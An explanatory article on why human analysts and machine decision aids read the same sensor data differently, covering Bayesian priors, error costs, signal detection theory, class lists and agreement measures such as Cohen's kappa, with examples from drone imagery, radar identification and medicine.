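# How people and machine decision aids interpret the same sensor data differently, and how the difference is measured

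## What it means for a person and a machine to read the same input differently

A decision aid is a system that turns data into a label, alert, ranking or recommendation for a person who decides. Armed forces use decision aids on radar tracks, satellite images and drone video. Hospitals use them on scans, and some cars display the objects that their software has detected. The person usually has some of the same data and interprets it too. An interpretation, whether the person's or the machine's, is a meaning assigned to the input, such as "airliner" or "hostile". Two interpretations of the same input diverge when they differ, regardless of which is right. Research on divergence comes from vision science, medicine, machine learning, human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) and investigations of military accidents.

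### One drone frame, two paths

A single frame of drone video might show a road with a pale patch beside it, a few dozen pixels across, that could be a vehicle.

A machine receives the frame as a grid of numbers. A detector, a program that finds and names objects, passes the grid through layers of learned filters. The early layers respond to edges and textures, the later ones to larger patterns, and engineers call these responses features. The detector uses these features to compute a box around each candidate object and a score for every class on its list, such as car, van, truck or bus. The class with the highest score becomes the label, which comes with a confidence score between zero and one. Boxes that score below a chosen threshold do not appear on the screen. A classifier only picks a class for a whole image or for a patch that someone has already cut out.

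A machine can lose small objects early on this path, so its reading can differ from a person's before it computes a class score. *DroneScan-YOLO* (Bellec, 2026) used a public collection of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, in which 68 percent of the labelled objects occupy fewer than 32 by 32 pixels. A standard detector, YOLOv8s, shrinks each frame during processing, so even in its finest detection layer, a patch of 8 by 8 pixels becomes a single point. That detector missed 62 percent of pedestrians. Bellec's redesigned version, which used images with twice the width and height and kept a finer layer, missed 37 percent.

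The confidence score is easy to misread. *Computer Vision based Automated Quantification of Agricultural Sprayers Boom Displacement* (2025) explains that some detectors calculate it by multiplying the certainty that the box holds any object by the probability of the class if it does. An object score of 0.9 and a truck score of 0.8 give 0.72. An analyst would like a score of 0.8 to mean that such detections are correct eight times in ten, a property called calibration. Zhang and Su (2026) point out in *Correctness Metric Matters* that decisions in search and rescue or surveillance depend on this. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network that sorted images by whether they contained a vehicle gave scores too close to zero and one.

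A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. An analyst can ask it what is standing beside the road, so the wording of the question is part of the input. Wording can matter a lot in a related family of detectors, which search for whatever the user describes. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a paper on agricultural images, reports that the same object can score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. The analyst also has to interpret the answer. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 answers from language models on five-point scales, including some answers to prompts about whether an approaching object was a ship. The raters found the answers fairly plausible on average, but gave a mean of only 2.43 for how openly the answers conveyed their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters agreed with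 one another only weakly.

The analyst, by contrast, usually has some context before seeing the frame. *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics* (Paul, Fendley and Gibbs, 2013), a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes how units send in requests for information, staff reduce these to standard intelligence questions, and the analyst watches the video to answer them. The analyst therefore sees the pale patch as a possible answer to a question, such as whether anyone has stopped along a convoy's route. The analyst also remembers earlier frames and may know the road. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis and Eye Tracking to Understand Imagery Analysis*, by Kurland, Gertner and colleagues, reports that analysts at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency combine imagery with geospatial data and other intelligence sources, and that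 some of what the senior ones know has never been written down. Even if the pixels are identical, a truck that has stood in the same spot every morning for a month means something different to the analyst from one that pulled in ten minutes before the convoy.

Paul and colleagues call this a semantic gap. People define what they are looking for in abstract terms, while the data describe the scene in the physical terms of the imaging device. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, make a similar distinction between "machine data" and "human information". In their example from emergency care, an algorithm uses health records to predict what a patient will need, but the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more. They offer the model as a framework for design, and nobody has yet validated it as a theory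 of behaviour.

Both people and machines use context. Zhang and Su kept the image of a person the same in infrared drone frames, changed the background, and found that the detector's confidence changed. At low resolution, warm pavement and parked vehicles produce heat patterns that look much like a pedestrian, and a detector can learn which backgrounds go with which targets. But the detector has no access to context outside the pixels, such as the convoy's timetable.

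To find out which reading is right, an investigator needs ground truth, the independently established correct answer. For research images this is usually a set of boxes drawn by human annotators. In the field it may be an inspection days later, or there may be none. Even with good annotations, some of the machine's recorded errors come from the scoring rule. The usual rule counts a detection as correct if its box and the annotator's box overlap by at least half, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In Zhang and Su's example, a person fills a box of 4 by 12 pixels, and a detection two pixels off horizontally and one pixel off vertically scores 0.30 and fails. Among the detections in their data that scored below one half and involved no competing object, 83.8 percent passed a test based on distance, which does not penalise small targets for their size.

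### Differences of observation, interpretation and action

In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) considers process plants, where operators work alongside automatic controllers. Wen defines human-AI conflict as a difference in how the operator and the machine observe, interpret or act on one or more variables, and gives a formula for each type of difference.

Conflict between the operator and the machine can start in three ways. Typically, they receive different values, draw different conclusions from them and then take conflicting actions. They may instead receive the same values but interpret them differently, and therefore act differently. Or their actions may conflict without any earlier difference, because one side provokes the conflict. In each case, the actions alter the plant, which affects what both observe next.

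*Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, a doctoral thesis (Wen, 2023), describes a simulated chemical reactor in which the operator and the controller receive different values. An attacker adds a slowly growing error to the controller's concentration reading. The operator, who has separate sensors, notices a mismatch, takes it for an ordinary sensor fault and fails to clear it. The operator then starts to close a coolant valve that the controller is opening. Each acts reasonably on the readings it has. The remedy is to fix the sensor feed, and the case does not show how a person and a machine would interpret the same evidence. The same is true of the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which Wen cites and which began with faulty sensor data.

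An analyst and a detector can differ in observation, interpretation or action, but only a difference in interpretation is divergence proper. If a broken link sends the detector an old frame while the analyst watches live video, they differ in observation. If both have the live frame and the detector labels a vehicle "truck" where the analyst sees a bus, they differ in interpretation. If both identify it as a bus, but the software recommends a closer look and the analyst moves on, they differ only in action.

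Wen's thesis attributes differences of interpretation to how each side gets from observation to meaning, which the earlier paper illustrates with a picture of a helmet. The network assigns a probability to each of its classes, while the person considers a few possibilities and settles on one almost immediately. The numbers in the illustration are invented, and Wen concedes that the account of the person's reasoning is an assumption, since nobody can inspect the process directly. Wen also counts an operator's hesitation or surprise as a conflict of interpretation. That seems to describe working life accurately, but hesitation is much harder to measure because it produces no label to compare with the machine's.

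### Why the input is seldom the same

In a laboratory, a person and a program can receive the same image file, but in service the operator usually looks at a display that machines have already processed. As early as 2013, Paul and colleagues described software that stabilised video, overlaid it with data from other sensors, and let analysts set zones in which it ignored small background movements. To save bandwidth, a system could transmit objects that moved or had a heat signature in fine detail and the rest of the scene much more coarsely. An analyst looking for a cold, parked vehicle would then get a poor picture of it, because the system had given that part of the frame low priority.

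Current systems do far more of this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and each one appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. In 2024, the deployment at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, which the platform brings together on a single map. Analysts are still responsible for validating the labels, but checking a frame that already shows the machine's answer is a different task from identifying what is in an unmarked one.

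A stretch of road without a box on the display may be empty, or it may hold an object that scored just under the threshold or vanished when the detector shrank the frame. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied. Misses are common when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on one collection of road images and tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects.

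In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, proposes making machine detection the standard first pass over imagery. Manual scanning would be an exception that someone has to justify, and analysts would still judge meaning, intent and consequence. The volume of imagery is a strong argument for this, since sensors now produce more in a day than Cold War interpreters handled in a year. But few people would look at the frames in which the detector had found nothing, so people could rarely dispute its reading of them.

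The machine also lacks information that the operator has, such as an intercepted radio call or a conversation with the previous shift, so the two may disagree because they have different information rather than different judgment. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2018), in *People and AI See Things Differently*, draw two overlapping circles, one for what people perceive and one for what machines perceive. Infrared falls only in the machine's circle, and the meaning of a siren perhaps only in the person's. In practice, the overlap is about as close as the two come to sharing an input. Amershi and colleagues argue that designers should present the machine's evidence there, for example as a heat map on the slide that a pathologist is already examining.

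### Disagreement and error

Two readings can differ without telling anyone which is wrong, and they can match and both be wrong. Four combinations are possible.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | They agree, correctly. | They disagree. The person can correct the machine. |
| **Person wrong** | They disagree. The machine could correct the person, who may dismiss it. | Both are in error. If only two answers exist, they agree; if there are more, they may give different wrong answers. |

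In a demonstration by the mapping-software company Esri, a model labelled an object near San Diego airport an aircraft, with 35 percent confidence, but an analyst who looked closer found that it was a boat in the bay. Cases like this are the reason for pairing people with machines. Amershi and colleagues think the two are unlikely to err in the same places, and they cite a simulated partnership in breast cancer diagnosis that cut human error by as much as 85 percent. The figure is based on the assumption that the team can accurately tell whose reading to follow. In practice, Amershi and colleagues write, people miss the machine's mistakes, see mistakes where there are none, or run out of time.

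When a person and a machine disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong answer, and then nothing signals the error. Suppose each sorts the same 1,000 frames into "military" and "civilian" and gets 900 right. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 180 frames and share about 10 errors. If they err on exactly the same frames, they will never disagree and will share all 100 errors. Agreement is then 100 percent instead of 82 percent, but neither is more accurate, and ten times as many errors pass without a disagreement to flag them.

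A processed display can produce that kind of overlap, because a person who sees the label before studying the image can no longer check the label independently. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers concluded that organisations should evaluate algorithms together with the people who use them. Testing each alone would give the two accuracy figures in the example above but would not reveal the shared errors.

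A person and a machine can also give an input the same label while interpreting it differently. An analyst may call a vehicle hostile because of the route it took, while a machine may output the same word because the outline resembles its training examples. Their labels may stop matching when the vehicle turns around. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) warns that the output of generative systems can hide deep differences of this sort. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes something similar in office work. Members of teams that used AI agents believed they were pursuing one objective but held subtly different ideas of it, and often found out only at the next meeting.

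Whether harm follows is a separate question that depends on how someone uses the label. Pierson notes that much analysis only requires knowing whether an object is a tank or a truck. Targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, a distinction that has legal consequences and affects escalation. If the analyst and the machine both mistake a T-90 for a T-72, the count of armoured vehicles stays the same, but a decision to strike may change.

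## Why identical evidence can support different conclusions

An air-defence officer and a decision aid can receive the same radar track and disagree about it without either having misread it. They may have started from different assumptions about what was likely, or they may judge the consequences of an error differently. They may be choosing from different lists of possible answers, or one may have information about the aircraft that the radar does not show. People and machines can also rely on different features of an image and need different amounts of time to gather evidence, but they can disagree even without these differences.

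### Different priors

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It starts from a prior, the probability that a reader gives to a conclusion before considering the present input. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability for a conclusion divided by the probability against it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, gives invented figures that make the ratio easy to calculate. Suppose a radio interrogator, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, gets no reply. That happens with 90 percent of hostile aircraft and 40 percent of friendly ones, a ratio of 2.25. A report on the data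 network identifies the aircraft as hostile, which happens with 20 percent of hostile aircraft and 5 percent of friendly ones, a ratio of 4. A visual observer cannot identify the aircraft, which happens equally often with hostile and friendly aircraft, a ratio of 1. Multiplying the three ratios gives 9, so the combined evidence is nine times more likely if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly.

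A program that engineers tuned on exercises in which half the aircraft were hostile might have a prior of 0.5. It starts with odds of 1 to 1, moves to 9 to 1 and ends with a probability of 0.90. An officer who has spent weeks beside a civilian air corridor might have a prior of 0.02. The officer starts with odds of 2 to 98, moves to 18 to 98 and ends with a probability of about 0.16. Both have applied the rule correctly, but if 2 percent of the traffic there really is hostile, the officer's figure is right. Among 10,000 tracks, this combination of readings would turn up for about 14 of the 200 hostile aircraft and about 78 of the 9,800 friendly ones.

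The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent, and Ralston warns that a network report may repeat an earlier observation by a similar sensor. If another ship reported the aircraft as hostile because it too got no reply, the true ratio is below nine. An officer who knows where the report came from can discount it, while a program that only multiplies will count the lack of a reply twice. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a NATO standard that converts each source's declaration into likelihoods using a table prepared in advance, so the results depend a good deal on who filled in the table and for what conditions.

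An image classifier usually acquires its expectations from its training examples. One common source is xView, a public collection of satellite images (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018). According to *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), it has 316,138 labelled buildings and 210,938 small cars, but only 55 helicopters. Unless engineers correct for this imbalance, a network trained on such data will tend to favour the common classes when an image is ambiguous. That tendency is sensible for images of a city but not for images of a helicopter base. An analyst's expectations come instead from briefings and experience, and few analysts could quantify them.

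### Different costs of error

Two readers who agree on the probability may still act differently. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting against the aircraft has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Holding back has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

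Suppose two officers both put the probability at 0.16 and must decide whether to sound an alarm. One is responsible for a ship within missile range and counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. That officer's threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.10, so the officer sounds the alarm. The other counts the two errors as equally bad, has a threshold of 0.50, and waits. If the decision were whether to fire, and shooting down an airliner counted as nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the threshold would be 0.90.

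A machine's output implies relative weights for the two kinds of error, even if nobody chose them. A program that labels each track "hostile" or "friendly" by picking the more likely class has a threshold of one half, which treats the two errors as equally bad. An engineer who lowers the score needed to display a detection gives misses more weight relative to false alarms. The formula is exact only if the scores are calibrated.

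Under Ralston's rule, the system declares an aircraft "hostile" when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds that the aircraft is friendly, multiplied by a ratio of harms. That ratio compares the extra harm of calling a friendly aircraft "hostile", rather than using the next label down, with the extra harm of withholding "hostile" from an enemy. In the main example, 90 percent of aircraft are friendly, so the prior odds are 9, and the harm ratio is also 9. The evidence must therefore be more than 81 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is friendly. A track with a likelihood ratio of 9 would be labeled "unknown-assume enemy". Under these settings, the system declares only 13 percent of hostile aircraft "hostile", along with 0.06 percent of friendly ones.

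If 99 percent of aircraft are friendly, the ratio required to declare one hostile rises to 891. The strongest evidence of hostility that Ralston's four sources can produce has a ratio of 270, so the system never declares anything hostile. The sensors work as well as before and still rank the tracks in the same order. Ralston notes that this ranking depends only on the sensors, while the thresholds depend only on priors and costs.

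### Sensitivity and criterion

An investigator usually sees an observer's answers, but not the prior behind them or how seriously the observer takes each kind of error. Signal detection theory uses those answers to separate how well the observer can tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes" (the criterion). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which each case produces some amount of evidence and the observer says "yes" when that amount passes a threshold. Cases with a target produce more evidence on average, but the bell curves for cases with and without a target overlap, so any threshold leads to some errors.

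The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of target frames that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other frames that do. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of frame apart. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes", and a negative c means the observer is inclined to say it.

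| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90% | 20% | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Person | 69% | 5% | 0.50 | −1.64 | 2.14 | +0.57 |

The person and the machine separate targets from clutter almost equally well, though the machine looks far better at finding targets if only hits are counted, and worse than the person if only false alarms are. If both also received the same amount of evidence from every frame, they would disagree on about 21 percent of the frames with targets and 15 percent of those without, and the machine would report a target in every disagreement. Moving either criterion to match the other would remove nearly all of these disagreements.

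A criterion can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, using a formula in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026). The machine in the table says "yes" once the ratio reaches 0.63, so it does this even when the evidence slightly favours "no". The person says "yes" only once the ratio reaches 3.4. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the machine's criterion is the best possible one in a region where about 61 percent of frames contain a target, and the person's is the best where about 23 percent do. But the person might instead expect targets in half the frames and regard a false alarm as 3.4 times as bad as a miss. The answers alone do not show which explanation is correct.

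*FearCaut-Qwen* applies the theory to a vision-language model that judges whether damaged buildings are unsafe. The baseline model could separate unsafe buildings from the rest, but its criterion was so strict that it rarely called one unsafe. According to the paper, a looser criterion can raise accuracy on a test with many unsafe buildings even if the model has become no better, or has become worse, at telling buildings apart. The same could happen to a targeting aid tested on a set of images with many targets.

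The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If their widths differ, d′ can change even when only the criterion has moved. Equal sensitivity also does not show that the same frames are difficult for a person and a machine.

### Different lists of possible answers

The radar example allowed only two conclusions. Most classifiers have a longer list, but it is still fixed before the input arrives. *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes a conventional classifier as giving the probability of each class on the assumption that the right class is on the list. These probabilities add up to one even if an object belongs to none of the classes, in which case all of the probability goes to wrong answers. A detector can also give every class a low score and display no box.

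The 60 classes in the xView list include building labels such as "shed", "aircraft hangar", "damaged building" and "facility", but not "school". A detector trained only on that list must label a school as something else or leave it unmarked. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes another large satellite collection, sorted by what places are for. Its 63 categories include "educational institution", "hospital" and "military facility", as well as "false detection" for anything that fits none of the others. Two machines, one trained on each collection, could label the same picture of a school differently only because their lists differ.

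Neither list has a class for people or for what they are doing. A drone detector that does have the class "person" might give the same label to a man aiming a rifle and a man with his hands up. If it has a class for "combatant" but none for "surrendering", it may label both men combatants. An analyst can write "three men with raised hands, one waving a shirt" even if nobody anticipated the scene.

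Training determines what the labels on the list mean. It adjusts the program to give a higher probability to the label that an annotator chose for each image. In the program's output, "facility" therefore means whatever resembles the things that annotators marked as facilities. Annotators sent the project team questions such as "What differentiates a facility from a building?", according to Lam and colleagues. They were also instructed to use a general class, such as "truck", when they could not tell which kind it was. Some of the objects labeled "truck" are thus trucks of uncertain type, but the label does not show which ones.

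The training objective also contributes to the difference. The target is usually one for the correct class and zero for all the others. Few analysts would say that mistaking a hospital for a barracks is no worse than mistaking it for a hotel, but the standard objective penalizes both errors equally if the model gives the hospital the same probability in each case.

In other systems, the designers write down the definition. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) counts a military helicopter as hostile if it is attacking and non-hostile otherwise. An officer who knows that the helicopter fired on a convoy an hour ago may well call it hostile on its way home, using a different definition of the word.

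Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) show in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that a classifier can learn the mistakes in its training labels. They had people relabel 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with one label per image. About 38 percent needed more than one label, and about 4 percent fitted none of ImageNet's classes. Measured against the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rose from 76 to 82 percent, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's original labels, stayed at 90 percent. On images where a single new label contradicted the old one, EVA-02 was right only 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. EVA-02 was still the better classifier overall, but some of its apparent skill came from reproducing the original annotators' mistakes. The new labels are not perfectly neutral either,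 because the annotators saw suggestions from models as they worked.

One remedy is to let the machine answer "unknown", usually by scoring how well the input fits the known classes and rejecting it if the score falls below a threshold. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) does this for drones identified by their radio signals, so that a type absent from training should be labelled unknown. This is hard because the things a system has never encountered vary so much. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that a common early method, which assumed unknown objects would get low probabilities, struggled with this variety. Even a correct "unknown" gives the operator much less information than a description would.

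Vision-language models are less bound by this limit because they can answer in any words they have learned. When Kisel and colleagues told models to choose from the full list of 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of the answers were still not on it. Earlier tests had marked such answers wrong. Matching each one to the nearest name on the list raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 43 to 53 percent, so many of its recorded errors had been differences of vocabulary.

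A decision aid may lose the detail in an open-ended description before the operator sees the result. In *GeoVision Labeler*, by Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), one model describes a satellite image in ordinary language and a second assigns the description to one of the user's classes. The system was 93 percent accurate at deciding whether an image contained buildings. But if the first model wrote "a school with a playground" and the user's only classes were "buildings" and "no buildings", the operator would see only "buildings".

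A model that can answer freely may still answer poorly. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) notes that models trained mostly on ground-level photographs have trouble with overhead views. In *Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), general-purpose models struggled with satellite images until the researchers trained them further on a limited set of examples. In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025), a comparison on farm images, the best general model scored 62 percent when choosing from a few options and 30 percent when answering freely, while a conventional classifier trained for the task scored over 95 percent. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the size of the gap is out of date.

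People can think of explanations that aren't on a fixed list, but they lose this advantage when they must record their answer by choosing from one. Ralston took five labels from a system developed for the US Navy's Aegis ships: "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". An operator who may enter only one of these cannot record "airliner, probably off course".

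### Knowledge from outside the input

A person often knows things about a case that no sensor has recorded. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on judges who use software to predict reoffending, distinguishes the data that judge and software share from what only the judge observes, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. Similarly, a radar officer might get a phone call saying that an airliner has just taken off late. Suppose such a call is ten times as likely if the aircraft is civilian as if it is hostile, and that the officer and the machine had both put the odds of "hostile" at 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.90). The call would lower the officer's odds to 0.9 to 1 (a probability of 0.47), while the machine's estimate would stay at 0.90.

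In Bayes' rule, this kind of knowledge works like another sensor. Ralston added three sources to the original four: whether the aircraft was following airspace rules, where it had come from, and whether anyone had seen it do something hostile. None was very reliable alone. When the system was set to catch half of the hostile aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft it wrongly declared hostile fell from about 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. The figures are again invented, and the improvement depends on the new sources being independent of the old ones.

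Christie and colleagues measured how outside information affects a network's ability to classify real overhead images. They write that it can be difficult or even impossible to tell what a building is for from a single overhead image. They trained one network on images alone and another on images plus metadata, including the approximate location, the date and the angle of the sun. They scored both with F1, which runs from zero to one and combines the share of a network's answers that are right with the share of real cases that it finds. Adding metadata raised the average score from 0.678 to 0.722 and the score for "educational institution" from 0.495 to 0.548. For "flooded road", a network that received only the metadata scored 0.625, about twice the score of the network that received only images.

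Much of that gain probably came from better priors rather than better reading of the images. Floods happen in particular places at particular times, and the researchers had collected their examples of flooded roads from a limited set of places. When they removed every test case that the metadata-only network had got right, adding metadata to the images raised the average only from 0.685 to 0.695. Newer networks and analysts also face the problem of separating what an image shows from what its location suggests.

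When an aid displays only its conclusion, the operator cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from different observations or different interpretations. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), a theoretical paper in economics, models how a rational person would respond. If the aid has detected something the operator missed, the operator has good reason to reconsider. If it has only interpreted the same track differently, the reason may be weaker or stronger, depending on whose understanding is better. An operator who sees only the word "hostile" has to guess which case applies, and changes their view by an amount between what the two cases would justify.

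The designer of a decision aid does not know what the operator knows. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers a program that chooses which facts about a case to show a person. It proves that choosing them as if the person had no private information gives the best worst-case result, provided the person is what the paper calls a sophisticated agent. An operator under pressure may not meet that condition.

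### Do priors and costs change the interpretation?

One could object that differences in prior expectations, or in what people stand to lose, are not differences in interpretation. Both readers of the radar track accepted that the evidence favoured "hostile" by nine to one, although one of them began with a different expectation or had more to lose.

The objection is largely right about differences in how people weigh the consequences of a mistake. Two officers who both give a probability of 0.16 and then act differently have interpreted the evidence the same way. But operational systems usually show a label instead of a probability, and the label may already reflect how those consequences were weighed. Under Ralston's rule, two ships with identical sensors and priors could display different labels for the same aircraft because their commanders weighed the consequences of a mistake differently.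 An investigator who had only the displays would record a divergence, and would need the probability behind each label to find out whether the interpretations really differed.

The objection is weaker for priors. "Hostile" is a conclusion about the aircraft, so a reader who gives it a probability of 0.90 interprets the track differently from one who gives it 0.16, even though both weigh the evidence identically. This difference doesn't show whether expectations also change what a person perceives, but experiments can test that by varying how common a stimulus is and the penalty for each error.

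Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed people a series of lines. After each line disappeared, a prompt told them either to say whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line or to reproduce its length. They did not know in advance which task was coming, so they could not look at the line differently for each. In some blocks one kind of line was more common, and in others one kind of mistake carried a larger penalty. In a third condition, arrowheads on the lines created the Müller-Lyer illusion, which makes a line appear longer or shorter than it is.

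All three changes shifted people's answers in the first task, by 0.79 standard deviations for frequency, 1.08 for cost and 0.67 for the illusion. When people reproduced the lines, the illusion changed the lengths by 1.29 standard deviations, while frequency and cost had almost no effect (0.15 and −0.12). People who expected long lines said "long" more often, but the lines apparently looked no longer to them. The illusion moved the criterion by changing what people saw, so a shift in criterion does not always reflect a change in strategy. The measure c cannot distinguish a change in strategy from a change in perception.

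A second set of experiments, with 505 participants, used faint striped patches that were sometimes absent. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) made patches appear on 90 percent of trials, penalized a miss five times as heavily as a false alarm, or flashed a small cue that drew attention to the location. People reported whether a patch was present or adjusted a second patch to match its contrast. At first, all three changes seemed to make the patches look stronger. But part of the effect came from how often people set the contrast to zero, which amounts to answering "absent". Once the researchers separated those responses, the cue still raised the contrast people reproduced, while the frequency and penalty changes had little or no effect.

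When the researchers then removed the present-or-absent question, the effect of frequency disappeared but the effect of the cue remained. They could not repeat the test for cost, because the penalties depended on people answering that question. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* cites a survey in which about two thirds of consciousness researchers thought that changing the payoffs does not change what people perceive. The results fit that view. Lines and striped patches are very simple, though, and the 2026 paper leaves complex objects to future work. The experiments cannot rule out that an analyst who expects a missile launcher really sees a blurred truck differently.

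Investigators can vary the same things for a machine, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does with language models that judge whether a text was written by AI. The prompt states that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts are AI-written, which should move the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) propose a general rule for interpreting such results. A difference between people and an AI system probably comes from the system's objectives or role if it changes when they do, and more likely from how the system represents its input if it persists. They do not test the rule with an experiment, and a machine that ignores an instruction about frequencies would appear to represent the input differently.

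Giving the machine the officer's prior of 0.02 for the radar track would test whether their different priors explain the disagreement. If the machine's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.16, the priors explain all of it. If it stays near 0.90, the machine either isn't using the new prior or is weighting the evidence far more heavily than the officer does.

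## How divergence is measured

The simplest measure of divergence is the share of inputs to which a person and a machine give different answers. An operations room could calculate it from its logs, without ground truth. However, it depends mostly on how accurate the two are. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 90.5 percent of inputs, as Athreya and Malladi (2026) calculate in *More Accurate, Less Human*. If each is right about 72 percent of the time, the figure is 60 percent under the same assumption. A new detector can therefore agree with analysts more often than the old one did just because it makes fewer mistakes.

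Accuracy also limits how often two readers can disagree. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that two very accurate models cannot disagree on many items. If each is wrong on 5 percent of items, they can disagree on at most 10 percent, and they reach that maximum only if they never err on the same item.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for comparing human raters. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used it to measure how consistently two observers are right and wrong on the same items, and called the result error consistency.

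Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the errors are independent, both observers are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed agreement is the share of items on which both were right or both were wrong. Subtracting the expected agreement gives the excess over chance. That excess could be at most 1 minus the expected agreement, and kappa is the fraction of this maximum that the two observers reach:

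κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Suppose an analyst and a detector each label 200 images, and each is right on 160.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| **Person wrong** | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The person and the aid are both right or both wrong on 152 of the 200 images, an observed agreement of 0.76. Each is right on 80% of the images, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Both are wrong on 16 images, twice the 8 expected if their errors were independent.

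Athreya and Malladi show that kappa's numerator is twice the covariance between the two observers' results, with each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The covariance is the share of images that both got right minus the product of their accuracies, here 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04. Kappa therefore measures whether the machine tends to fail on the images that the person finds hard.

Kappa is zero when the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and one when they fall on exactly the same items. It is negative when each observer tends to succeed where the other fails. Negative values rarely get near −1, because two fairly accurate observers are both right on many items even if their errors never overlap. The lowest possible value in this example is −0.25, under the bounds that Geirhos and colleagues derive.

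Even a kappa of one would not show that the two observers work in the same way, because similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that always return the same sorted list but reach it by different steps.

Whether 0.25 is high or low depends on how consistent people's errors are with one another. Athreya and Malladi measured this with the answers of ten people who had identified black silhouettes of everyday objects. The average kappa across all 45 pairs of people was 0.489, which serves as the human-human ceiling for that task. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) divide the score between a machine and people by the score among people on the same images. If the ceiling were 0.489, the detector's 0.25 would be about half the human level.

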